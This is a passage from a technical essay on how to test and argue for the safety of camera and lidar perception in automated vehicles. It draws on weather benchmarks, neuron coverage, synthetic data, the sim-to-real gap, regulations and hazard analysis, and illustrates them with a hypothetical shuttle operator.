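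Mahin and colleagues tested empty cells, while *LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) reports results for filled ones. It compares networks trained on labelled ACDC images of all four conditions. The networks assign every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road or person, and are scored by their mean IoU over the classes, in per cent.

| Network | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
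| RefineNet | 65.7 | 55.5 | 68.7 | 65.9 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 69.1 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 69.6 |
| HRNet-W48 | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |
| LiDSeg | 74.0 | 64.6 | 78.6 | 77.2 |

Night is the worst condition for all four, by 8 to 10 points, although night images were in the training data. The average also hides the results for people, the class that matters most to a shuttle. On a separate set of images, smaller versions of LiDSeg scored between 67% and 70% for people in fog, rain and snow, but only about 40% at night. Leta and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to their network's design and partly to the sensor noise, uneven lamplight and loss of fine detail that come with darkness. Adding night images to the training data cannot recover detail that the camera did not record.

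They also trained networks on one condition at a time. Those trained only on night images scored up to 12 points lower at night than networks trained on all four conditions. Images of fog, rain and snow therefore seem to have helped at night, although the single-condition networks also had fewer images overall. Counting the images in one cell doesn't measure the benefit of images from other conditions or of a larger training set.

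In another comparison, they trained two networks of equal size on the same street scenes with computer-generated fog. A widened version of an existing network reached 56.9% in dense fog, while LiDSeg, which also learned to reconstruct the clear image during training, reached 74.2%. Any coverage figure for the fog images would be the same for both networks. Abrecht and colleagues describe a related problem, in which two networks perform equally well by the measure used in training but have different weaknesses.

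The score in a cell also depends on the confidence threshold, the level of certainty at which the detector reports an object. Average precision covers all thresholds, whereas a vehicle has to use one. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set themselves a limit of 20% missed objects. A threshold that met the limit on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. They then chose a separate threshold for each condition, using the highest one for which

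$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \le 0.2,$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration images from that condition and $\hat{R}$ the average share of objects missed in them. With 50 images, the detector may miss at most 18.4%, and the margin allows for the small sample. This brought the night figures back within the limit, at a cost of 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A shuttle that braked for that many phantom objects could not run a service. For a safety case, a score in a cell is therefore useful only with the threshold and the false alarms beside it.

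Sometimes the attribute used to measure coverage is a poor predictor of performance. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five lidar detectors, which find cars from laser reflections, on 4,100 labelled frames from winters in northern Michigan. All five had been trained on clear-weather data, yet they did better as the snowfall grew heavier. Removing the reflections from falling snow raised the scores further, so the flakes did interfere with detection. But cars in heavy snow returned more laser points, possibly because settled snow makes them larger and less shiny. The number of points on a car and its distance best predicted whether a detector found it, while the intensity of the snowfall predicted almost nothing. A company that sorted its results by snowfall alone might wrongly conclude that falling snow improves lidar detection.

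The shuttle's ODD has no attribute for distance. The company could fill all 216 cells with images of people five metres from the camera and learn nothing about how well the detector finds a child at 25 metres, who occupies a twenty-fifth as many pixels as the same child at five metres. Sorting the detector's misses by distance and by size in the image would show whether either should be an attribute.

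### Counting neurons instead of conditions

Some researchers tried to measure coverage inside the network. Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017), by analogy with a long-established measure in software testing, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. If $a_n(x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$, and $h$ is a chosen threshold, the neuron coverage of a test set $X$ is

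$$NC(X) = \frac{|\{n : a_n(x) > h \text{ for some } x \in X\}|}{\text{number of neurons}}.$$

*DeepGauge* (2018) refined the idea by dividing each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counting how many sections the tests reach.

The analogy between neurons and program lines is weak. Tests cannot reveal a fault in a line they never execute. A neural network has no equivalent of a faulty line, because the same neurons contribute to right and wrong answers. A test can activate every neuron without producing any of the combinations of activations that lead to a mistake.

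Li, Ma, Xu and Cao soon argued, in 2019, that such criteria could be misleading. The main objection, as Cody and Freeman summarise it, is that most of the possible internal combinations never arise from natural inputs and many arise only from adversarial ones, which somebody has altered to fool the network. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the measure directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They generated test sets specifically to raise neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer defects found, less natural images and a bias towards certain output classes.

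Cheng and colleagues raised a different objection, that neuron coverage has no concrete connection to any property that a safety case needs to show. It also doesn't help a company decide what test data to collect. If the shuttle's test images lack wheelchair users on rainy nights, the company can arrange a recording session, but if no image activates neuron 4,012, nobody knows what to film. Cody and Freeman defend combinatorial coverage against the objection about unnatural inputs, arguing that set-difference coverage counts only combinations that occur in real data.

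### Models pretrained on web-scale data

Many perception systems now start from a backbone, a large network that someone else has trained on a huge collection of images, mostly from the web. A company adds a decoder, a small network that turns the backbone's features into boxes or classes. *DINOv3* (2025) kept the backbone frozen, trained only the decoder, and matched the best published result on ADE20K, a general benchmark for classifying pixels.

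Nobody can sort the backbone's training images into the shuttle's 216 cells, because the images have no rainfall readings and the developer may not release them. The company can count the decoder's training images in each cell, but a cell with none may not matter if the backbone was trained on thousands of similar scenes. Even many decoder images in a cell do not show that the backbone's features suit it. The company therefore cannot check a claim that the training data covers the domain, and its argument has to rest on tests.

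There is evidence that such backbones cope well with bad conditions. In *ICM* (2026), replacing an older backbone with DINOv3 significantly improved networks that learn from labelled clear-weather scenes and unlabelled ACDC images. *The Constant Eye* (2026) found that when the appearance of a driving scene changed, features from a frozen DINOv3 stayed consistent, while those from a more conventional network broke up and became noisy. In *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025), a detector with a DINOv2 backbone scored 69.5 for cars on rainy nights. One earlier detector averaged 10.1 over all classes in the same condition.

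*U-SEG* (2026) could not reproduce DINOv2's excellent result in a robustness competition. On Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes, DINOv2 did worse than ResNet50, a much older and simpler network, even after many attempts to improve its performance. It easily beat ResNet50 on the more varied ADE20K dataset, and the paper attributes DINOv2's poor Cityscapes result to the lack of variety in the driving data. If that is right, a company that trains on one city's streets may lose some of the benefit it expected from DINOv2.

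*LiDAR-Anchored Collaborative Distillation for Robust 2D Representations* (2026) reports that DINOv2, after further training on driving images, performed much worse than a method that also learned from lidar, in tests that included night and rain. One of its experiments directly contradicts the idea of filling coverage cells. Using only clear daytime images in the first stage of training gave better results in adverse conditions than including adverse images.

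The favourable studies support choosing such a backbone more strongly than they support relying on it. All three papers also propose their own methods, so DINOv2 does not account for all of the gain in the detector's scores. The evidence on consistent features concerns the decoder's input, not how many pedestrians the whole system misses. The shuttle company still has to measure its system's miss rate in each cell, at the threshold it will use on the street.

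Those tests also have to be independent of the training data, which is harder to guarantee with a pretrained model. Abrecht and colleagues note that Cityscapes assigns each city to only one of the training, validation and test sets. A company cannot enforce such a separation when the pretraining images come from a web collection it has never seen, which may include any public test set. The shuttle company can avoid part of the problem by testing on its own unpublished recordings. If its supplier later replaces the backbone, the company's list of training images and its coverage figures will stay the same, but the miss rates will have been measured on a model that is no longer in the vehicle.

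## Filling gaps with simulated and synthetic data

After a year of recording, the shuttle company still has no images of wheelchair users on lit roads at night in light or moderate rain. With three kinds of road and two degrees of occlusion, that leaves 12 of the 216 cells empty. The company could ask volunteers to come out on the next wet night, but it cannot schedule the rain and may not find 20 people who are willing. It could also produce the images with software. Abbaspour and colleagues give the usual reasons for doing so, that software can supply rare or dangerous scenes in large numbers and reduce the cost of collecting data.

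### Four ways to produce an image

| Method | What engineers control | Where the labels come from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering in a physics simulator | Everything in the scene, including the camera | The simulator's record of where each object stands | Building the 3D models |
| Adding weather to real images | Kind and strength of the weather | The annotations of the original image | Almost none |
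| Rebuilding and editing recorded scenes | The vehicle's path and the objects in the scene | The annotations of the original drive | A good recording of every scene |
| Generating video with a world model | Layout, weather and time of day | The layout that engineers supply as input | Heavy computing |

In a physics simulator, engineers place 3D models on a virtual street, set the sun, lamps and weather, and define a camera. The simulator then calculates the light that reaches each pixel. Abbaspour and colleagues cite Adver-City, whose makers used the simulator CARLA to recreate dangerous road layouts from accident reports, with glare and heavy fog. The shuttle company would need models of its route, several wheelchairs, and seated people of various sizes in various clothes. It would also have to model the water drops on its camera housing, since a virtual camera has clean glass by default.

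Fog is the simplest example of adding weather to a real image, although the shuttle's ODD excludes it. If a pixel shows an object at distance $d$, its new value is

$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,\bigl(1 - e^{-\beta d}\bigr),$$

where $J$ is its value in the clear image, $A$ the brightness of the fog and $\beta$ the fog's density. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, $\beta$ is about 0.039 per metre, so a person 25 metres away keeps 38% of her contrast. The program needs a distance for every pixel, which can come from lidar. Nobody in the image moves, so the original boxes still fit.

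Rain is harder to simulate. A filter that draws streaks over a dry image doesn't add the reflections of headlamps on wet paving or the drops on the glass. The company could apply such a filter to its images of wheelchair users on dry nights, but the images would still lack much of what makes a wet night difficult.

Reconstruction starts from the recordings of one drive. In Gaussian splatting, a common technique, a program represents the street as many translucent coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered views match the recorded images. Engineers can then move the camera, take out a parked car or add one. Waymo (2026) points out that such scenes break down visually when the simulated route departs too far from the recorded one, because no camera recorded the street from there. Changing the weather or the light is also difficult. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting*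 (2025) notes that few studies have tested whether the technique's images help to train a detector. In its own test, simulated scans improved detection precision on real validation data.

A world model is a neural network trained on many videos to generate new ones, which can show how a scene changes as a vehicle moves through it. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu et al., 2025) describes the system that the chip company NVIDIA built on such a model.

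1. A program draws the labelled contents of a recorded drive, such as boxes for vehicles, lane lines and crossings, as a plain video from the camera's position.
2. A language model rewrites the description of the drive and changes only the weather or the time of day. The world model then generates a realistic video that follows both the drawing and the new description.
3. Another model extends the front view to as many as six cameras.
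4. A vision-language model looks for glitches, such as objects that vanish, and discards the faulty videos. It discarded 3%.

Each real clip yields seven variants, from snow to the low sun of early evening. The boxes drawn at the start also serve as the labels, so the labels are right only if the generated video matches them. If the model leaves out a pedestrian, the detector trains on a box with nobody in it. The filter's instructions cover visual glitches but do not mention comparing the video with the boxes. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale generation takes a lot of time and computing.

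Waymo built a world model on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor to Genie 3 in October. In Waymo's model, engineers can steer the simulated vehicle, rearrange the road and its users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's model produces lidar data as well as camera images, and it can turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

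### What the extra images do for training

Ren and colleagues measured the benefit on lane detection. They trained a detector on 2,000 real clips, then trained it again with an equal number of generated clips in each pass through the data. They also tried Albumentations, a software library that imitates rain, fog and darkness by altering pixels. They tested on 2,800 other real clips. The scores below combine the share of lane lines the detector found with the share of its reported lines that were correct.

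| Training data | All conditions | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real clips only | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| Real clips and pixel filters | 0.546 | 0.483 | 0.551 | 0.558 |
| Real clips and generated video | 0.566 | 0.506 | 0.572 | 0.581 |

Generated video raised the score by 10% in rain and 9% in fog. The pixel filters took almost no compute and achieved about half of that gain in rain and fog, and a third of the gain at night. The gain from generated video shrinks as real data accumulate. With 20,000 real clips, it was only 2.4% in fog. A company with few recordings therefore gains the most, but it also has the fewest real images for checking the gain.

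The evidence on rarer objects covers buses and trucks. Ren and colleagues generated lidar scans from the labelled layouts of 1,000 real clips and trained a detector on the real and generated scans together. Average precision rose from 0.155 to 0.181 for buses and from 0.195 to 0.203 for trucks, but fell from 0.371 to 0.366 for cars. The drop for cars could be due to chance, since the paper reports a single figure for each case with no measure of spread. The layouts came from the same clips as the real scans, so the detector saw new versions of buses it already had, but no buses in new places. The same method would give the shuttle company more images of the wheelchair users it has already filmed.

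Ren and colleagues also tried to correct a known weakness in their recordings, which contained too few scenes with pedestrians and cyclists and too few sharp left turns. They searched unlabelled footage for 1,000 such clips, kept 400 for testing and generated 3,000 weather variants from the rest. The network in this experiment predicted the vehicle's path and did not detect objects. When the variants equalled 2% of the real clips, its average error fell by 11% in scenes with pedestrians or cyclists and by 7% on left turns, but hardly changed overall. The effect is large for so little data, but they first had to find real examples of the rare scenes.

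Adding more synthetic data can also make results worse. For a vehicle detector that used all six cameras, adding half as many generated clips as real ones raised the score in fog from 0.320 with real data alone to 0.328, but adding an equal number lowered it to 0.317. Pixel filters showed the same pattern on extreme weather in a public dataset from Waymo, where the lane score rose from 0.378 to 0.389 with the smaller amount and fell to 0.369 with the larger one. These differences are small, but a company that never compares against real data alone would not notice a loss.

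*Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) reports a more instructive failure. Its detectors learned to find road users in roadside lidar scans using only data from digital twins, which are virtual copies of particular real sites. Four differences between the twins and the sites determined how well the detectors scored.

- The twins contained no walking pedestrians.
- A simulated scan had about 220,000 points, while the test scans were cropped to 50,000.
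- Simulated objects were smaller and sparser than real ones, and their boxes were tighter than the boxes that annotators draw.
- One twin was out of line with the position of the real sensor.

Better graphics would not have fixed these problems, because the pedestrians were missing from the simulation, and its makers and the annotators had different ideas of where a bounding box should end.

### Runway images from five sources

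Research on landing aircraft by camera relies on synthetic images because few real ones are public. *LARD* (Landing Approach Runway Detection, 2023) introduced a dataset made mostly with Google Earth Studio, a tool that renders views from satellite imagery. It defined the cone of positions from which an aircraft can approach a runway and took its images from inside it. It included only 103 images from real landings because labelling them by hand was slow.

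Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) extended the dataset to five sources in *LARD 2.0*. Three are virtual globes, which drape satellite photographs over terrain, and two are the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator. They chose 260 busy airports with about 980 runways and covered the approach from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold. For each runway and source, they drew ten random viewpoints in each of three distance bands. Rendering took 15 to 40 hours per source. After they discarded images with broken runway textures or viewpoints below ground, about 110,000 remained.

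Labelling the images required some manual work because the public database of runway corners is typically wrong by a few metres, and each image source places the same runway in a slightly different spot. Bougacha and colleagues therefore placed a virtual camera above every runway end in each source. They labelled the threshold markings in 500 of the resulting images by hand, trained a detector on them, and used it to find the corners in the rest. A program then used the corrected coordinates to label all the images from a source within minutes.

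They then trained eleven detectors on different mixtures of the sources and reserved half of the airports for testing. The detector trained on all five sources did best on average. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on images from every other source. Among the detectors trained on a single source, the one trained on Google Earth Studio did best, perhaps because that tool combines satellite photographs with 3D buildings.

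Every test image came from one of the same five sources, so the experiment shows how well detectors transfer between renderers. It does not show how well they perform on images from a camera in an aircraft. Agreement among the five renderers is encouraging, but all five could lack something present in a real approach, such as rain on the windscreen.

The limits of the simulation tools also shape how the operational design domain is defined. Bougacha and colleagues restrict theirs to optimal weather, partly to keep their data sources comparable, because some of them cannot render night or bad weather. Excluding conditions that the tools cannot render makes the domain easier for a dataset to cover. The team plans to use the flight simulators for clouds, night and seasons.

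Another experiment added runways seen from just outside the approach cone, with at least one parameter over its limit but within twice the permitted range. A detector trained without these runways as targets still found 4,632 of the 8,178. One trained with them as targets found 7,808, but its average precision inside the strict domain fell from 0.70 to 0.63, because each detected runway outside the cone counts as a false alarm. Synthetic data make such an experiment cheap, since nobody has to fly an aircraft outside the cone to collect images. Whether the extra detections are desirable depends on how the aircraft responds to a runway it is not lined up with.

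### Synthetic images as evidence

Synthetic training images only need to improve the detector. A company can add generated images of wheelchair users to its training set, for example, and measure on real images whether they help. When synthetic images are used in the test set, the safety claim is based on the detector's performance on them, so errors in the images carry over into the claim.

A coverage figure does not distinguish between the two uses, or between synthetic and real images. If the company renders one image for each of its 12 empty cells, coverage rises to 100%, although the company has learned nothing about wheelchair users on wet nights. It should report that real images cover 204 cells, or 94%, and list the 12 that have only synthetic ones so that an assessor can ask about them.

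Training and test images should also come from different sources. The detector trained on X-Plane images would have looked excellent if Bougacha and colleagues had tested it only on X-Plane images. A shuttle company that uses one world model for both training and testing would get the same false reassurance, because the detector can learn the model's peculiarities, such as the way it draws spokes.

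Failures on synthetic images are more useful than successes because engineers can check them on a real street. If the detector misses a rendered wheelchair user, they can stage the scene and see whether it also misses a real one. If it detects the real person, they have lost only an evening. A success on the rendered image gives them nothing to follow up, and any flaw that the rendering failed to expose remains in the vehicle.

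Testing a vehicle requires more than the single images that are enough to test a detector. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), replaying recorded data is insufficient because the surrounding traffic does not react to the vehicle. In a closed-loop simulation, other road users react, and the sensor data change as the vehicle moves. This also matters for perception, because if the shuttle sees a pedestrian late and brakes hard, the detector then has to work on images that differ from those in the recording.

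### Measuring the sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a model's behaviour on simulated or generated data and its behaviour on real data. Engineers need matched real and synthetic scenes to measure it. Virtual KITTI 2, for example, is a rendered copy of recordings from KITTI, a real driving dataset, and follows the same camera path frame by frame. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a complete digital replica of Mcity, a test site for automated vehicles, so engineers can stage the same scene on the track and in simulation.

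Suppose the shuttle company has 1,000 matched pairs, each showing one person, and runs its detector on both images of every pair.

| | Missed in the simulated image | Found in the simulated image |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in the real image | 5 | 15 |
| Found in the real image | 15 | 965 |

The miss rate is 2% in both the real and the simulated data, and the detector gives the same result in 97% of the pairs. Yet the simulation reproduced only 5 of the 20 real misses. The equal rates may be a coincidence that does not hold in the next condition tested, and an engineer who studied the simulated misses would mostly be investigating problems that do not exist.

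Let $d$ be the share of pairs in which the detector finds the person in the simulated image but misses the real one. Every real miss is either a miss in both images or one of these, so

$$m_{\text{real}} \le m_{\text{sim}} + d,$$

where $m_{\text{real}}$ and $m_{\text{sim}}$ are the two miss rates. In the example, $d$ is 1.5%, which is too large to support a limit of 0.5% whatever the simulated miss rate is. To show with 95% confidence that $d$ is below 0.5%, the company needs about 600 pairs with no such case among them. But if it had 600 real images from a cell, it could measure the miss rate there directly and would not need the simulation.

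Simulation therefore reduces the need for real recordings only if the gap between simulated and real results in cells with plenty of real data can be used to predict the gap in cells with none. The company can partly test this by measuring the gap for adults on dry nights and for adults at dusk in the rain, using both to predict the gap for adults on wet nights, and checking the prediction against its real images. An accurate prediction would make the same method more plausible for wheelchair users, but would not prove that it works for them.

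A synthetic image can match a real one for safety purposes without matching it pixel by pixel. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) compares images at four levels: the pixels, the network's internal features, its outputs, and the errors that affect safety. A badly drawn pedestrian 200 metres from a slow vehicle fails the pixel comparison, but the flaw is harmless to safety. Conversely, an image can look perfect and still produce a different output, because a small change in the input can change what a network detects. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a photorealistic image is guaranteed to stand in for a real one only if the remaining difference is too small to alter the network's output.

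Cheng and colleagues' definition of safety-aware fidelity has a weakness because it requires only that the detector make the same safety-relevant errors on a synthetic image as on at least one real image that fits the same description. Suppose the detector misses the wheelchair user in 10 of 50 real images of a scene. A rendered image of that scene then passes whether the detector finds her or misses her. Matched pairs avoid this problem because each rendered image is compared with only one real image. In experiments on images aligned with KITTI, Cheng and colleagues tuned a generator so that it reproduced more of the detector's real safety errors. The best settings for this were not necessarily the best for visual similarity.

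A network can also produce the same output for different reasons. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fidelity*, imagine a system that steers left by 20 degrees because of a pedestrian in a real image and because of a road sign in its synthetic counterpart. Their method finds the smallest part of each image that would have to change to alter the output, and compares the two parts. On 2,126 image pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2, it exposed differences that comparing outputs had missed. The researchers warn that close matching suits only the reproduction of real scenes. If engineers add a hazard that was never there, the synthetic image has no real counterpart, as is usual in an empty cell.

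Many developers of image generators report a feature distance instead, because it needs no pairs. The most common is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A general image-recognition network turns every image into a list of numbers, its features, and the distance compares the two sets of lists:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_s\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\bigl(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_s-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_s)^{1/2}\bigr).$$

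Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ are the average features of the real and synthetic images, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_s$ describe how the features vary together. The distance is zero if both match. It compares whole sets of images, so it hardly changes if the generator drops a pedestrian from one image in 500. It also depends on a different network from the one in the vehicle. Safaei and colleagues cite evidence that this distance and LPIPS, which compares two individual images, are both poor predictors of performance on practical tasks. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) therefore also checks the generated frames more directly, by testing whether detectors trained on real images work on them.

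Part of the gap between simulated and real data comes from the sensor. *VisionSIM* (2026) describes a simulated copy of a commercial lidar, calibrated against the real device. Modelling the shape of the lidar's light pulse, its glare and the distortion caused when light arrives faster than the sensor can count it reduced the simulation's distance error by about 1.5 metres.

Engineers who adjust a simulator to match real images need to measure the remaining gap on real images they did not use for the adjustment. In *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, corrections of systematic differences typically kept only a quarter to three quarters of their validation gain on the test data. Adjustments that suited the few objects in a validation set reduced performance on the test set.

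### What regulators ask of a simulation

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, and ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise when no component is broken, both require scenario-based tests. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, point out that the ISO standard does not specify how to generate scenarios or how to tell whether a set of them is good enough. They reviewed 159 articles on generating scenarios and concluded that the results did not meet the standard's requirements, which include covering the whole ODD and foreseeable misuse. The review predates the world models described above, but rendering a scenario more realistically does not help to decide which scenarios to test.

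The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where governments negotiate international vehicle regulations, has published guidance on when to trust a simulation. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, contains very similar principles. Both list five properties, which the shuttle company could turn into questions.

| Property | Question for the shuttle company |
|---|---|
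| Capability | Can the simulator produce drops on the camera housing, and what can it not produce? |
| Accuracy | How closely do the detector's results on simulated images match those on recordings? |
| Correctness | Are the simulator's data and algorithms sound? |
| Usability | Do the people who run it have the training, and does somebody control the versions? |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit this ODD and this claim? |

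The manufacturer has to validate the simulation against physical tests and justify the tolerance it applies. Neither document sets a maximum gap for camera images, so how strict the check is depends on the tolerance the manufacturer proposes and the authority accepts. The inequality above gives one way to choose this tolerance, since a tolerance on $d$ is useless if it exceeds the miss rate in the safety claim.

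Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that developers generally collect or generate training data to represent a previously specified ODD, as safety authorities recommend. An applicant may therefore train on rendered runways, but objective DM-08 in EASA's guidance on learned components still requires confirmation that the datasets are appropriate. For a landing system trained on images like LARD's, this would mean showing that the detector finds runways in real views through a windscreen as well as in images from five renderers.

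### What a generator has never seen

If a physics simulator can render only what its makers modelled, and a learned generator only what it learned from its training videos, then a company cannot use synthetic images to learn about conditions on which nobody has information.

Ren and colleagues accept that learned generators in general struggle with rare scenes because their training data contain few of them. They responded by training on more footage. NVIDIA's model was trained first on tens of millions of video clips, then on 20,000 hours of driving selected for a balance of weather, light and traffic. The lane detector in their experiment was trained on 2,000 short clips. The generator was therefore trained on far more real rain than the detector, and part of the detector's gain in rain probably comes from that extra footage. This is a good reason to use a generator in training, but the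 gain depends on the real rain in those 20,000 hours.

Waymo replies that broad video training covers events its own vehicles never observed, such as encounters with a tornado, a lion or an elephant. This is a good answer for appearance, since online videos show what these things look like. But ordinary videos contain no lidar data, and Waymo taught the model to produce it in a later stage of training specific to its own sensors. The model's lidar image of an elephant is therefore an extrapolation from whatever Waymo's lidars had recorded. Waymo could easily check it against a lidar scan of a real elephant. Waymo's announcement of the model included many generated scenes but no figures on how closely they match real sensor data.

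Two recalls show that an impressive simulation reveals little about how the vehicle will perform. In February 2026, Waymo presented a generated video of a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in the water. In May it recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some could not avoid standing water, and in late June it recalled 3,871 because some might enter closed construction zones on fast roads. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese column on world models and road works, warns against blaming the world model. The fault may lie in perception, if the vehicle fails to recognise a closure, or in planning, if it recognises the closure but gives priority to avoiding something else. The column also argues that situations covered in training can lead to new failures when combined with speed, traffic and temporary signs.

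Most empty cells involve more ordinary things than an elephant. The shuttle company has images of wheelchair users and images of wet nights, and lacks only images of the two together, which a generator may well produce convincingly. But a combination can include things that appear in neither set of images. On a wet night, some wheelchair users wear a rain cape that covers the chair and most of the wheels. A generator that adds rain to a dry recording will probably leave out the cape, because it is instructed to change the weather and keep the rest of the scene the same. Engineers could ask for the cape if they knew about it, and they could find out by filming a few wheelchair users in the rain.

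## Searching for conditions nobody listed

The shuttle company knows it has no images of wheelchair users on wet nights, but none of its documents mention rain capes. If a cape hides the wheels and the detector misses the person, the cape is an unknown unknown, a hazardous condition inside the ODD that nobody has identified. Counting cells cannot reveal it, because a wheelchair user in the rain belongs to the same cell with or without a cape.

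ISO's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a fault such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Hazards that start with a fault fall under an older standard, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 was under review in August 2026.

The standard sorts driving situations into four areas, depending on whether the developers know about them and whether they make the vehicle behave hazardously. For the shuttle, the four areas might look like this.

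| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low sun in the lens, once tests have shown that the detector misses people in the glare | An adult crossing on a dry day |
| Unknown | A reflection in a shop window that makes the shuttle brake | A man carrying a ladder, whom the detector finds anyway |

The examples in the bottom row were unknown to the company until somebody wrote them down. The main aim is to shrink the set of unknown hazardous situations, which ISO labelled Area 3 in a draft of the standard. Once the company discovers such a situation, it can improve the detector or exclude the situation from the ODD. Birkemeyer and colleagues point out that the classification depends on the system as well as the scene. The company therefore cannot simply copy another operator's list of hazardous situations, and a new version of its own detector may fail where the old one did not.

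ISO (2022) defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. The condition activates a functional insufficiency, a weakness already in the system. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the insufficiency is the system's limited accuracy.

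Suppose the shuttle approaches a lit junction on a rainy night. The shop window straight ahead reflects a woman on the pavement, and rain on the glass hides the window frame. The detector reports a person ahead, the shuttle brakes hard, and a standing passenger falls. The reflection is the triggering condition, and the insufficiency is that the detector cannot distinguish a reflection from a person. Every attribute of the scene has a permitted value, and the company's test data may already include 20 people in those conditions. A low miss rate would not have warned the company, because it measures how often the detector fails to report a real person, and here the detector reported a person where there was none.

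### How a condition escapes the list

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes roads as an open context, meaning an environment that nobody can specify fully because it changes over time and contains unknown and even unknowable conditions. The shuttle's tests can miss a condition for several reasons, and the reason largely determines which kind of search can find it.

| Cause | Shuttle example | Why the tests miss it |
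|---|---|---|
| An attribute is missing from the taxonomy | Reflective surfaces, such as shop windows | Images with and without reflections count towards the same cell |
| An object class is missing from the labels | A toddler in a pushchair, when annotators draw a box only around the adult | There is no label for the toddler, so the test records no miss |
| Nobody tested an interaction of listed values | A partly hidden child at dusk | The test set can contain every pair of values without this combination |
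| The model relies on a feature no human would name | A faint pattern from one camera's image processing, present in most training images of children | People who look at the images see nothing unusual |

ISO calls a missing attribute or class an insufficiency of specification, and gives the example of an uncommon road sign missing from the specification. The other two causes usually lead to performance insufficiencies, because a detector can fail to meet a correct specification.

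### Asking experts systematically

Safety engineers use hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) on complex systems such as chemical plants. A team applies a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "other than", to every parameter of the system and asks what each deviation would mean. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applies the method to computer vision. It models how information travels from a scene to an algorithm and divides the route into seven locations, including light sources, the medium that light passes through, objects, the camera's optics and its electronics.

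The locations have 52 parameters in total. Pairing each with 17 guide words gave 884 combinations, which several experts interpreted separately before comparing results. They ended up with 947 meaningful entries, because one combination can have several meanings. The work took nine experts, including Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, a year. When *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (Zendel, 2023) described the checklist again, it had more than 1,000 entries.

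The guide words lead to conditions that a list of weather and road types would omit. Applying "where else" to the direction of light gives the case of light reaching the sensor from an unexpected direction, which could lead the shuttle company to consider the shop window. Another entry is a light source that flickers at 50 Hz, which might make a street lamp look dark in some frames if the camera's exposure is short.

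Zendel and colleagues tested the list on stereo matching, which uses two images to calculate distance. Six algorithms performed clearly worse on the listed hazards than on average. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017) extended the comparison to five datasets and nine algorithms, and again found that frames with listed hazards tended to be more difficult. It also listed test cases missing from all five datasets.

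This is good evidence that experts can predict what makes an image hard to process, but weaker evidence about a trained pedestrian detector, because the analysis uses a generic algorithm and doesn't account for what a particular network learned from its training images. The method is best at finding missing attributes. It can easily overlook a failure that needs three ordinary conditions at once, because each entry starts from a deviation in a single parameter.

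### Looking for disagreement in recordings

Vehicles in service record conditions that no expert thought of, but nobody can watch all the footage, so a program has to choose what people look at. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes a method from other researchers, which is to run two different autopilots in the same vehicle and save the moments when they disagree. It also describes saving inputs for which the model outputs low confidence, then analysing them offline and improving the dataset.

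Disagreement between two systems reveals a miss by one only if the other detects the person. Suppose the shuttle company runs a second detector over recordings of 100,000 people. Each detector misses 500 people, including 300 that both miss. The disagreements expose 200 of the first detector's misses. The 300 that remain hidden are probably the hardest cases, and detectors trained on the same images are likely to miss many of the same people.

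Using low confidence to choose which inputs to save has a similar weakness. Salay and Czarnecki note that a common measure of confidence, an input's distance from the boundary between two classes, becomes less reliable for rarer inputs. A rare input can therefore receive a confident wrong answer, and the program will not save it.

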